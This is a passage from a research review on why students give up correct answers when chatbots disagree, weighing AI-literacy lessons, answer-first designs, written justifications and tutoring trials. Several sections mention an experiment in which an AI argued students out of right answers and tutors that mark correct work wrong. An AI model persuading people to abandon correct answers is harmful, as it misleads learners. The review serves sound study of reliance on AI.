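The calculation gives every right answer equal value, however the pupil reached it, but a teacher may not. Bo and colleagues point out that over-reliance in education can also stop people from developing skills. A school might therefore accept a lower score on today's exercise if pupils did more of the work themselves. That would be a reason to limit use of the chatbot during practice, but it wouldn't make it useful for pupils to disbelieve right answers.

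### Reading, practice and the choice of test

The results may differ because the French pupils practised while the Estonian pupils only read, but the studies differed in too many other ways for the trials to confirm this. The French workshop lasted two hours, while the extra Estonian text took about three and a half minutes. The French pupils were also three to five years younger and worked on a different subject.

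Reading alone has sometimes worked. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text made people less likely both to accept wrong AI advice and to reject correct advice. Puppart and Aru's own text may have failed partly because it told pupils little they didn't know. Its readers felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not clearly so about its limitations.

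The two tests also gave pupils very different chances to use what they had learned. The Estonian text advised pupils to ask ChatGPT the same question several times, ask for its reasoning and verify facts elsewhere. But the test showed a fixed screenshot, so pupils could not ask questions and could only check the maths, which the text had not taught them to do. In France, pupils had a live chatbot, and the researchers counted the behaviours the workshop had taught, such as rewriting prompts and asking follow-up questions.

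The trials may therefore not conflict. The French workshop's clearest benefit came after vague prompts, which can be fixed by asking a better question. The ages puzzle included all the information GPT-4o needed, but the model still answered incorrectly. The French trial doesn't show whether the workshop would help with a mistake like that.

Practice in judging answers may also need feedback to work. In the study by Jones and colleagues, students did not become warier of a bad adviser without feedback. A pupil could likewise judge dozens of chatbot replies and learn little about when to doubt them if nobody says which ones were wrong.

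Knowing more about AI in general may not help much either. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), a review, concludes that AI literacy brings people's trust closer to what a system warrants instead of simply raising it. According to the review, newcomers tend to reject all AI advice, people with moderate knowledge judge it best, and very frequent users may rely on it too much. That is hard to reconcile with Spillner and colleagues' study of dropout predictions, in which newcomers to AI gave up right answers more often than experienced users did. In the French trial, pupils' scores on the questionnaire about AI were essentially unrelated to how well they did on the science problems.

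*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) reports a larger trial in China that measured harmful switches after several weeks of practice. The trial involved 480 vocational students in 24 classes. Over four weekly sessions on career decisions, some classes, chosen at random, practised a five-step procedure that included reviewing the evidence and comparing alternatives. The researchers gradually withdrew the written prompts for each step, so that students had to remember the procedure themselves.

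After the training, students who had used AI gave their own judgement on ten problems, then all saw the same AI advice and judged again. Some of the advice was sound, while the rest contained factual errors, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or lacked necessary information. Because students answered before seeing the advice, the results should show whether they could identify bad advice or just distrusted AI advice in general. The trial finished in 2026, but its registry entry gives no results. The researchers registered the trial only after it had finished, which makes it harder to verify that they chose their main measures in advance.

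### Building a chatbot that makes mistakes

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 pupils aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots in workshops in the United States. The pupils wrote rules for their chatbots and used sliders to set how confident, formal, assertive and open about its limits each one should sound. They then tested their own and each other's chatbots for mistakes.

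The researchers set up the chatbot to give some wrong answers. A second AI model graded each pupil's instructions for clarity, detail and coherence. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply so that it still read smoothly but was wrong. The pupils could not turn this off, and the interface did not show when it was happening.

Afterwards, the middle and high school pupils said they knew more about chatbots' tendency to make things up. But the study had no control group, relied on pupils' ratings of their own knowledge, and did not test whether they would keep a right answer when a chatbot disagreed.

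Pupils who knew that chatbots make mistakes still built ones that sounded confident. On a scale from 1 to 3, the average confidence setting was 2.7 among elementary pupils, 2.6 among middle school pupils and 2.3 among high school pupils. The high school pupils made their chatbots more open about their limits. The age groups attended different kinds of workshop, so age may not explain these differences.

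Some middle school pupils made chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose. One pupil turned up the chatbot's confidence because such a chatbot has to be "pretty confident and know that they're right, even if they're not". Another called a deliberately wrong chatbot "pretty trustworthy" because it did what it was meant to do. Ozturk and colleagues see this as a different idea of trust, based on whether a chatbot serves its purpose rather than whether its answers are true.

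Setting a chatbot's confidence by hand could still teach pupils that a confident tone is no evidence of accuracy, because they can make the chatbot sound certain while it gives wrong answers. This seems more likely to stop them from giving up a correct answer for a wrong one than a general warning that chatbots make mistakes, but nobody has tested it in this setting.

The inserted errors may have taught pupils a less useful lesson, that clear instructions make a chatbot reliable, because the system stopped adding errors once a pupil's instructions were good enough. One middle school pupil told the chatbot always to double-check its information and said this "helped a lot", citing the phrase "double check the information" in the chatbot's displayed reasoning. But the chatbot may not have checked anything. The system may have stopped inserting errors simply because the new rule earned the instructions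 a better grade.

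## Requiring an answer before the AI is seen

A lesson about chatbots has to help pupils days or weeks later, when they are reading an AI's answer and nobody is there to mention its likely faults. Another approach is to intervene while they are using the AI. People are often advised to think before consulting an AI, and some researchers have built software that enforces this by hiding the AI's answer until the person has given their own.

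### The 2021 experiment on cognitive forcing

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea of a cognitive forcing function from medicine. It is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think, such as a checklist or a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

The 199 participants, American adults doing paid tasks online, looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. In the others, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

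Two ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. There were also three forcing designs. In the first, people made their own decision and could update it after seeing the suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace.

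| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Compared with working alone, wrong advice reduced people's right answers by at least 84% with the ordinary designs and at least 45% with the forcing designs. This large improvement did not raise overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing ones. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small drop cancelled most of the gain from the cases where it was wrong.

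Buçinca and colleagues pooled the results of the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore evidence for forcing in general, but it does not show that answering first works better than a delay or a button.

The researchers also reported that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. The average ratings support this only weakly. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the designs' lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked their system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. But this correlation would appear under any design, because people who trust an AI more will accept more of its mistakes.

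People high in need for cognition seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of completely right answers (both the ingredient and its replacement correct) from 2% to 11%. Among people low in need for cognition, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups got better at picking the ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, so the unequal benefit appears only on the harder task, which hardly anyone got right.

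Later evidence on need for cognition is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people low in this trait. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), Pitts, Rani and colleagues gave 50 computing undergraduates good and bad programming advice. Students higher in need for cognition rejected less of the good advice, but the researchers found no clear link between the trait and following the bad advice.

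### Changing who answers first

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) directly tested the effect of answering before seeing the AI's advice, using trainee teachers in China. In the main comparison, 148 trainees read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading advice was to call on pupils at random because this pupil was supposedly not engaged.

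Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. One group chose a plan and a reason before seeing each recommendation, and the other saw the recommendation from the start. Both groups answered twice, so having a second attempt does not explain any advantage for the answer-first group.

| | Answered first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer, misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
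| Copied the misleading advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right final answer, good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Yan also counted changes of answer in the group that answered first. Students changed from right to wrong in 10.3% of all cases with misleading advice, and from wrong to right in 19.5% of all cases with good advice. These are not yet switch rates, because they include cases where no such change was possible. To convert them, write p for the percentage of first answers that were right, x for the percentage of cases in which students moved to the right answer despite misleading advice, and y for those in which they left it despite good advice. Then

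53.5 = p − 10.3 + x

65.2 = p + 19.5 − y.

Neither x nor y can be negative, and p should be about the same in both equations because each scenario came with good advice for some students and misleading advice for others. So p lies between about 46% and 64%. The harmful switch rate is then between 16% and 23%, and the helpful switch rate is between 36% and 54%. The equations also imply that x and y add up to about 18 points. Students often changed their answers in ways the advice did not suggest, so some of the harmful switches may have been second thoughts that the AI did not cause.

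Whether answering first is worthwhile depends on how much it lowers scores when the AI is right, which Yan could not measure precisely. In the raw figures, answering first raised scores by 16.2 points when the advice was misleading and lowered them by 1.0 point when it was good. On those figures, it would raise average scores unless the AI was right more than about 94% of the time. After Yan adjusted for students' earlier scores, the loss with good advice was closer to 4.5 points, which lowers that limit to about 78%. The adjusted results for good advice are compatible with anything from a small gain to a loss of about 12 points.

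The result was less favourable when people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. In the last experiment, 86 adults answered alone and saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted them. They gave up 16% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, and corrected 59% of their wrong answers when it was right. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, slightly better than if they had always deferred to the AI.

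Yet when the AI was wrong, people who answered first did worse than those who saw its verdict from the start. They ended on the wrong answer in about 38% of such cases, compared with 28%. This happened because a quarter of their first answers contained the same mistake as the AI's, so no disagreement prompted them to look again. Kokje and colleagues point out that answering first gives better results if those cases are excluded. But people who saw the verdict from the start would have made some of the same mistakes alone, and their cases are still included in that comparison.

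Yan's students may have gained more from answering first because their AI gave an interpretation as well as a verdict. An argument that a quiet pupil is not engaged can change how someone reads the rest of the scenario. The word "mismatch" next to two faces has much less effect on what a person sees. The face-matching result is also imprecise, since each person saw only about three wrong verdicts in each condition.

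In the face-matching task, another 80 people were no more accurate overall when they could choose whether to see the AI's verdict than when it always appeared. Given the choice, they asked for it on 26.5% of pairs. They tended to follow the verdicts they asked for, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

Thinking first also takes time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, had 393 people read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision. People who started without a chatbot wrote better essays than those who had it from the beginning when given 30 minutes, but worse essays when given 10. The researchers measured essay quality, not resistance to wrong advice, but the result suggests that a compulsory first attempt could hurt a pupil who is rushing to finish.

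### How a first answer helps and how it can hurt

A learner who answers first has to read the question, decide what matters in it and work towards a result before the AI has suggested how to see the problem. They can then compare the AI's answer with their own and see plainly where the two differ. Someone who reads a fluent wrong solution first may agree with each line and never notice that they would have done it differently.

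Some learners will then go back to the problem, and others will assume that the AI is right. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a mammogram's classification after seeing an AI's output gave two kinds of reason about equally often. Either the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, or they trusted it more than themselves.

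A first answer can also become an anchor, a starting point that people are reluctant to leave. This may be why participants in Kokje and colleagues' study kept so many wrong answers when a highly accurate AI contradicted them. When they did accept a correction, they were less confident in it than in the right answers they had defended.

People hold to their first answer more firmly when they are confident in it, whether or not it is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports on 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, after adjustment for which of the two was right. Time spent on the first answer may have a similar effect. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues on predicting dropouts, people who took twice as long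 over their first decision had 18% lower odds of switching. They may have thought more carefully or just felt more committed.

Some learners have no answer to commit to, as *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out. A pupil who is new to a topic and has to enter an answer will often guess. A disagreement between that guess and the chatbot's answer carries little information, and the pupil might still anchor on the guess.

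### Delays and written reasons

Delaying an AI's answer gives people time to form their own but does not make them do so, and it may make the AI look better. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start replying. People used the chatbot similarly at all three speeds, but those with the 2-second version rated its replies as less thoughtful and less useful. Many took a longer wait as a sign that the AI was deliberating. If pupils do the same, a pause meant to encourage doubt could make them more likely to trust a wrong answer.

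The effect may depend on how people experience the wait. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found no detectable sign that users valued an answer more after a longer wait when they watched it being written, and long waits made them less likely to keep asking questions.

Asking for written reasons has better support. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) studied 129 students on a data science course at an American university. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Four were deliberately flawed. One of these, for instance, recommended a misapplied or invented theory and cited references that did not exist.

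Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones and 81% of the sound ones. Those who also had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41% of the flawed ones and 86% of the sound ones. Unlike the short text in the Estonian trial, this requirement did not make students reject more sound suggestions.

These are adoption rates for changes to a piece of writing, not harmful switch rates. The written reasons were often superficial, and some showed that students did not know enough about the subject to judge the suggestion. Having to write anything may have helped because it made clicking "accept" eight times slower.

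Requiring students to justify rejections as well probably mattered. If they had to give reasons only when they changed an answer, keeping the first answer would be easier, which might prevent helpful switches along with harmful ones.

### An AI that asks questions

A chatbot could also respond to a first attempt with a question. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested this with 400 adults learning to write equations for fencing problems. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with sides x and y and a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. The right equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

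Everyone had to try each problem before getting help. After a mistake, one group answered a series of questions from an AI tutor, while the others saw the right equation, with or without an explanation. The tutor's questions led people to the right equation after 131 of 206 errors (64%). On a test of the practised skills, the tutored group scored 9 percentage points higher than the groups that read explanations, a difference that was only just significant. The tutored group did no better on questions that went beyond those skills, and its practice took nearly twice as long (13.3 minutes against about 7).

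People who did the extra work found the session less frustrating than those who read explanations, which suggests that forcing people to think need not be unpopular. Some students ask for this kind of help. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *From Substitution to Scaffolding*, analysed 49 essays by International Baccalaureate students in Switzerland. In 26 of them, the students said they wanted AI that supports thinking instead of replacing it, for example by asking questions and holding back the solution.

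In the fence experiment, the researchers gave the tutor the correct equation, and it confirmed right answers and questioned only wrong ones. The experiment therefore did not test whether learners are protected against a wrong AI. An ordinary chatbot that has made a mistake could question a right answer, and the question can suggest to the learner that something is wrong.

*Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) describes this happening to a designer of a mechanical part. When an AI asked what would happen if the forces on the part "were set up incorrectly", the designer began to doubt a correct setting and changed it for the worse. Another designer, asked to explain a wrong setting, became more convinced of it. These are single cases, but they show that questions can lead people to abandon a correct answer or become surer of a wrong one.

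Other research on holding back the answer has had mixed results. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which questions that prompted people to reason made them better at spotting flawed claims. But *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people over-relied more on an AI that gave an explanation without an answer than on one that gave both. A one-sided explanation can suggest a wrong answer without stating it.

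### Settling the disagreement

In the experiment where an AI argued undergraduates out of answers they held with 95% confidence, all the students answered before seeing the AI, and 42% still gave up the right answer after a conversation with it. The experiment had no group that saw the AI first, so answering first may have helped some of the others keep the right answer, but it clearly was not enough to protect everyone. Students could see that the AI's answer conflicted with their own, and many chose the one that was defended more fluently.

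They had not recorded why they chose an option, so they had to reconstruct their reasoning from memory when the AI gave its argument. This may have been part of the problem. Yan's students had chosen a reason along with their answer, but the experiment cannot show whether that helped.

A learner therefore needs to keep the working as well as the answer. With both solutions written out, the learner can find the first step where they differ and test that step without relying on the AI's claims or anyone's confidence.

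Suppose a student has the correct equation for the dog yard, but a chatbot insists on 2x + 2y + 10 = 500. They disagree only about whether to add or subtract the 10-foot gate. The student can test both equations by setting x to 100 feet. The chatbot's equation makes y 145 feet, so the yard is 490 feet around and needs 480 feet of fence after subtracting the gate, but the daycare has 500. The student's equation makes y 155 feet, so the yard is 510 feet around and needs exactly 500 feet of fence. This check takes a minute, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the chatbot was.

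Such a check has to be easy enough that people will do it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. For factual questions, learners can open a source instead of doing a calculation like the one for the fence. In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026), students in lessons on climate change received a set of sources, and the researchers recorded how often the students checked the AI's claims against them.

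Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure is a poor substitute for testing the disputed step, since it may repeat the error with a new justification. Some disputes have no step that a novice can test, such as a choice between two diagnoses when the student has never heard of one of them. The student's first answer is still useful there, because it gives the student a specific question to ask a teacher. If no teacher is available, the student must judge who is more often right on questions of that kind, and deferring to the AI may be sensible.

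## Students using working chatbots on coursework

In most experiments so far, researchers decided when the AI would be wrong and made it wrong often. When students use a working chatbot, they choose what to ask, and researchers don't plan its mistakes. Researchers have recorded this kind of use in university quizzes, school maths lessons and tutoring trials. These studies did not measure how often students gave up a correct answer, but some show roughly how often it could have happened.

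### 315 quiz conversations

*Do Students Rely on AI?* describes a field study at Johns Hopkins University in autumn 2023. The university runs sessions in which students on introductory science, maths and economics courses work through problems with more experienced students. For three weeks, ChatGPT (GPT-4) replaced these helpers for the first 30 minutes of each session. Of the 216 students who could use it on their quiz problems, 182 did so at least once. They had 315 conversations in total, each between one student and the chatbot about one problem.

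The researchers classified each conversation by whether the chatbot's reply was factually correct, whether it addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. They treated every incorrect reply as failing to address the question, which leaves 12 possible combinations.

| Chatbot's reply | Followed, final answer right | Followed, final answer wrong | Not followed, final answer right | Not followed, final answer wrong |
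|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 | 66 | 35 | 46 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 6 | 39 |
| Incorrect | 17 | 13 | 9 | 17 |

Students ignored correct, relevant advice and got the problem wrong in 46 conversations (14.6%). They followed incorrect advice and got it wrong in only 13 (4.1%). The researchers concluded that these students did not over-rely on AI.

However, the students had far more opportunities to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. ChatGPT gave correct, relevant replies in 212 conversations and incorrect ones in 56. Students ignored the advice and failed in 22% of the conversations with correct, relevant replies, and followed it and failed in 23% of those with incorrect replies, so the two mistakes were about equally likely given the opportunity. Students followed 54% of the incorrect replies, not much less than the 62% for correct, relevant ones.

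The 13 conversations also set a rough upper limit of about 4% on the share of all conversations with harmful switches. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the 13 students would have had no correct answer to give up.

This limit depends on how accurately the researchers classified the conversations. Teaching assistants graded the final answers, but GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, answered the other three questions. Its answers matched those of human experts in more than 85% of the cases the researchers checked. With that much room for error, the count for a category of 13 conversations could easily be off by several.

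The labels also cover the chatbot's replies, which did not always answer the quiz problem. One student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy, and ChatGPT correctly replied that the change in entropy is heat divided by temperature. The student then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently because they had not converted Celsius to kelvin. Half of the students who followed correct, relevant advice still got the problem wrong.

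An incorrect reply could still contain the right answer. In one conversation, ChatGPT gave two results for the same calculation, −617.00 and −618.67, and the second was right. This may help explain why 17 students followed an "incorrect" reply and still succeeded.

### Which students follow flawed code

Pitts and colleagues measured students' confidence and trust, which the quiz study did not, in a study of 50 computing undergraduates at the University of Florida. Each student worked on 14 Python programming problems, and a chatbot suggested how to solve each one. Eight suggestions (57%) were sound. The researchers had planted a mistake in each of the other six, such as a wrong loop condition or a missing bracket. Students could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, which GPT-3.5 answered.

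Pitts and colleagues then compared students' questionnaire answers with how often they followed flawed suggestions and rejected sound ones. The table shows the statistically significant correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Questionnaire measure | Followed flawed suggestions | Rejected sound suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-efficacy (confidence in one's own programming) | Not significant | −0.31 |
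| Self-rated programming knowledge | Not significant | −0.44 |
| Need for cognition | Not significant | −0.31 |
| Trust in AI, before the task | Not significant | Not significant |
| Trust in this chatbot, after the task | 0.44 | Not significant |

Students with higher self-efficacy rejected fewer sound suggestions, as did students who rated their programming knowledge highly. The confident students therefore probably knew enough Python to recognise good advice. If confidence had simply made them stubborn, they would have rejected more.

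It is less clear whether confidence or knowledge helped students reject bad advice. With 50 participants, a correlation has to be about 0.28 or stronger to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Confident and knowledgeable students scored higher on "appropriate reliance", but this measure combines accepting sound suggestions with rejecting flawed ones. Most of their advantage may have come from accepting the sound ones.

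Shaw and Nave measured trust only after the puzzles, so they could not tell whether it led people to follow wrong advice or resulted from doing so. Pitts and colleagues measured trust before and after the task, and found that only trust after the task was clearly linked to following wrong advice. Although the first questionnaire asked about AI in general and the second about this chatbot, the results suggest that trust partly results from following bad advice without noticing that it is bad.

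Pitts and colleagues propose a "false-confidence loop", in which students accept a suggestion, feel satisfied, trust the chatbot more and then check less. A simpler possibility is that students who didn't spot the errors had no reason to lower their opinion of the chatbot. Researchers would have to measure trust repeatedly during the task to tell these explanations apart.

### Copying from a chatbot that was wrong half the time

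*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, also in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, pupils reviewed a topic, practised problems and then took an exam on similar problems without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Some could also use GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others could use GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints instead of answers. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.

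An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, analyses GPT Base's mistakes. The researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. GPT Base answered correctly 51% of the time. It used a faulty method in 42% of its replies, and in 8% it used a sound method but made an arithmetic mistake.

Pupils with GPT Base still got about 42% of the practice marks, against 28% for pupils without AI. The researchers' estimates imply that it raised marks by about 36 percentage points on problems it always got right, and lowered them by about 9 points on problems where it always used a faulty method.

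That 9-point loss is the study's best evidence that a chatbot's natural mistakes can replace pupils' right answers. Pupils without AI got 28% of the marks, so the loss would be roughly a third of what pupils would otherwise have earned on those problems. But the estimate is imprecise and assumes that marks fall steadily as the chatbot's error rate rises.

Arithmetic mistakes in the chatbot's answers reduced practice marks about as much as faulty methods did. Most pupils know arithmetic fairly well, so someone reading the solution should catch a calculation mistake more easily than a faulty method. Bastani and colleagues infer that pupils were copying the answers without working through them.

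This comparison is weaker than it looks because arithmetic mistakes were rare, and they could have been only about half as harmful as estimated. But the chat logs also point to copying, since pupils using GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, says in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) that students tend to use ordinary chatbots as "an answer machine". Pupils who copy before trying a problem have no initial answer to give up, so the loss of marks doesn't measure a harmful switch rate.

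Faulty methods had no detectable effect on performance on the matching exam problems, so pupils do not seem to have learned them. Copying harmed pupils in a different way. In the exam, those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same.

The Turkish trial and the Johns Hopkins study both tested GPT-4 in 2023. Newer models have since replaced it, so the error rates in these studies are a poor guide to those of current chatbots.

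### Five errors in 3,617 messages

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a much lower error rate. The trial involved 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted messages to some of these pupils, and human tutors approved, edited or replaced each message before sending it. The tutors found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts, or about one in 720.

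Most of the five errors were minor. One draft gave 2 instead of 3 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and another contained a stray Chinese word. The other three got a detail of the conversation wrong, such as which option the pupil had chosen.

Being accurate was easier for LearnLM in the trial than it is for a chatbot answering homework questions. LearnLM had the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the mistake. It also had instructions to guide pupils with short questions instead of giving them the answer. A message like "What's 2x − 10x?" contains no claim that could be false. One error in 720 messages therefore doesn't mean the model would get only one maths problem in 720 wrong.

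The count may also have missed mistakes in drafts that tutors had approved unchanged, because after the trial they reviewed only the 926 drafts they had changed. They had made about a third of their changes to improve factual or contextual clarity, which suggests that unclear or misleading wording was more common than outright error.

The trial could not show pupils abandoning a correct answer, because the sessions it analysed began only after a pupil had got a question wrong. It does show that a reliable tutor can be useful, since 93% of pupils whom LearnLM had helped under supervision got the question right on their second attempt, compared with 65% of those who received a written hint.

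### When students dispute a marked answer

In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested AI tutors without human supervision. They recruited 2,383 people to study for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Participants took a practice test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took another test. People with AI tutors improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, a benefit similar to that of human tutoring.

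The AI tutors wrote their own practice problems and answer keys. After a tutor marked an answer, the student could click a button labelled "I disagree with this answer — continue". Students did this for 523 of the 21,769 quantitative problems they answered (2.4%) and 120 of the 23,694 verbal ones (0.5%). The rate varied between models and was about 11% for quantitative problems with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model.

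A student who disputes the tutor's marking may be wrong, and the researchers did not check who was right in each case. Errors can also go undisputed. A student who gives up a right answer after the AI marks it wrong has no reason to dispute the marking, and neither does a student whose wrong answer matches a mistake in the answer key.

Disputes do seem to partly reflect accuracy. Human experts separately compared the tutors' lesson plans, and the models whose quantitative examples they judged more accurate tended to receive fewer disputes. For verbal problems, this link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Disputes may therefore help compare maths tutors, but they don't give any one tutor's error rate.

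A tutor that marks a right answer wrong puts a student in much the same position as the undergraduates in the persuasion experiments. *EduWild* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up themselves, calls this a "false error" and gives the example of a chatbot that rejects a valid proof because the proof differs from the model answer. In a similar account published by KQED, a journalist had to enter the same correct algebra answer three times before Khanmigo, Khan Academy's chatbot, accepted it. A student who was less sure of the answer might have changed it after the first rejection.

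### What a chatbot costs and saves

A simple calculation shows how much the chatbot's error rate matters. Suppose a student starts with the right answer to 60 of 100 questions and consults a chatbot on all of them. The student gives up 42% of right answers when the chatbot disagrees, the rate after a conversation in the experiment on undergraduates' most confident answers. When the student is wrong and the chatbot is right, the student switches 60% of the time. If the chatbot is wrong on a share e of the questions, then

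right answers lost = 100 × e × 0.6 × 0.42

right answers gained = 100 × (1 − e) × 0.4 × 0.6.

| Chatbot wrong | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time | 0.5 | 23.5 | 83.0 |
| 18% of the time | 4.5 | 19.7 | 75.1 |
| 50% of the time | 12.6 | 12.0 | 59.4 |

The error rate in the middle row is close to the share of Johns Hopkins conversations in which ChatGPT gave an incorrect reply. With these switching rates, the chatbot lowers the student's score only if it is wrong more than about 49% of the time. GPT Base was wrong about that often, yet it raised practice marks in Turkey. One likely reason is that those pupils could solve far fewer problems alone, so they had fewer correct answers to abandon.

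The 42% comes from an AI that was trying to persuade students, and the 60% is an illustrative assumption, but neither figure changes the result much when the chatbot is accurate. If the chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, a student who gives up every right answer it disputes still loses only 1.2 answers. The helpful switch rate would have to fall from 60% to about 1.3% before the 0.5 lost answers outweighed the gains. A lesson that made students reject more correct advice, as the short text did in Estonia, could therefore lose them several right answers while saving at most half of one.

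The calculation also assumes that the chatbot's mistakes are unrelated to the student's. If both tend to get the same hard questions wrong, the chatbot replaces fewer right answers with wrong ones, but it also corrects fewer of the student's mistakes. The calculation also assumes that students keep a right answer when the chatbot agrees, and that a wrong reply never prompts a student to find the right answer.

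An average of 2% can also hide large differences between tasks. *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students* (2026) found that GPT models answered university multiple-choice questions more accurately than smaller models but still made some errors. It also found that chatbot output helped students on some tasks and hindered them on others.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

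As chatbots make fewer mistakes, students have less reason to suspect any particular answer. Suppose a student who is right 60% of the time uses a chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time, on questions with two options. They disagree on about 40 of 100 questions, and the student is right in only 1.2 of those cases, so a student who checked every disagreement would find a chatbot error about once in every 34 checks. If the chatbot were wrong half the time, the student would be right in 30 of 50 disagreements, and checking would reveal an error much sooner.

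A chatbot's good record may also make students more willing to give up a right answer, as it seemed to in the persuasion experiment when feedback confirmed that record. If the harmful switch rate rose from 42% to 67%, the highest rate in that experiment, a student using a chatbot that is wrong 2% of the time would lose about 0.8 right answers per 100 questions instead of 0.5, which is still a small loss.

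The errors that remain may also be harder to recognise. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, separates obvious errors from more worrying ones. If the AI rejects a student's answer of €0.30 because the expected answer was 30 cents, the student should quickly notice the mistake. A gap in an explanation is much harder to notice. Some of the feedback, for instance, failed to mention that Spearman's correlation is suitable for ranked data, and a student still learning which method to use may not know that anything is missing.

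*Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) points out that errors are especially hard for already confused learners to detect. Human teaching assistants make mistakes too, but they can recheck what they told a student or ask the course instructor. The chatbots in that study did neither, so students had to notice the errors themselves.
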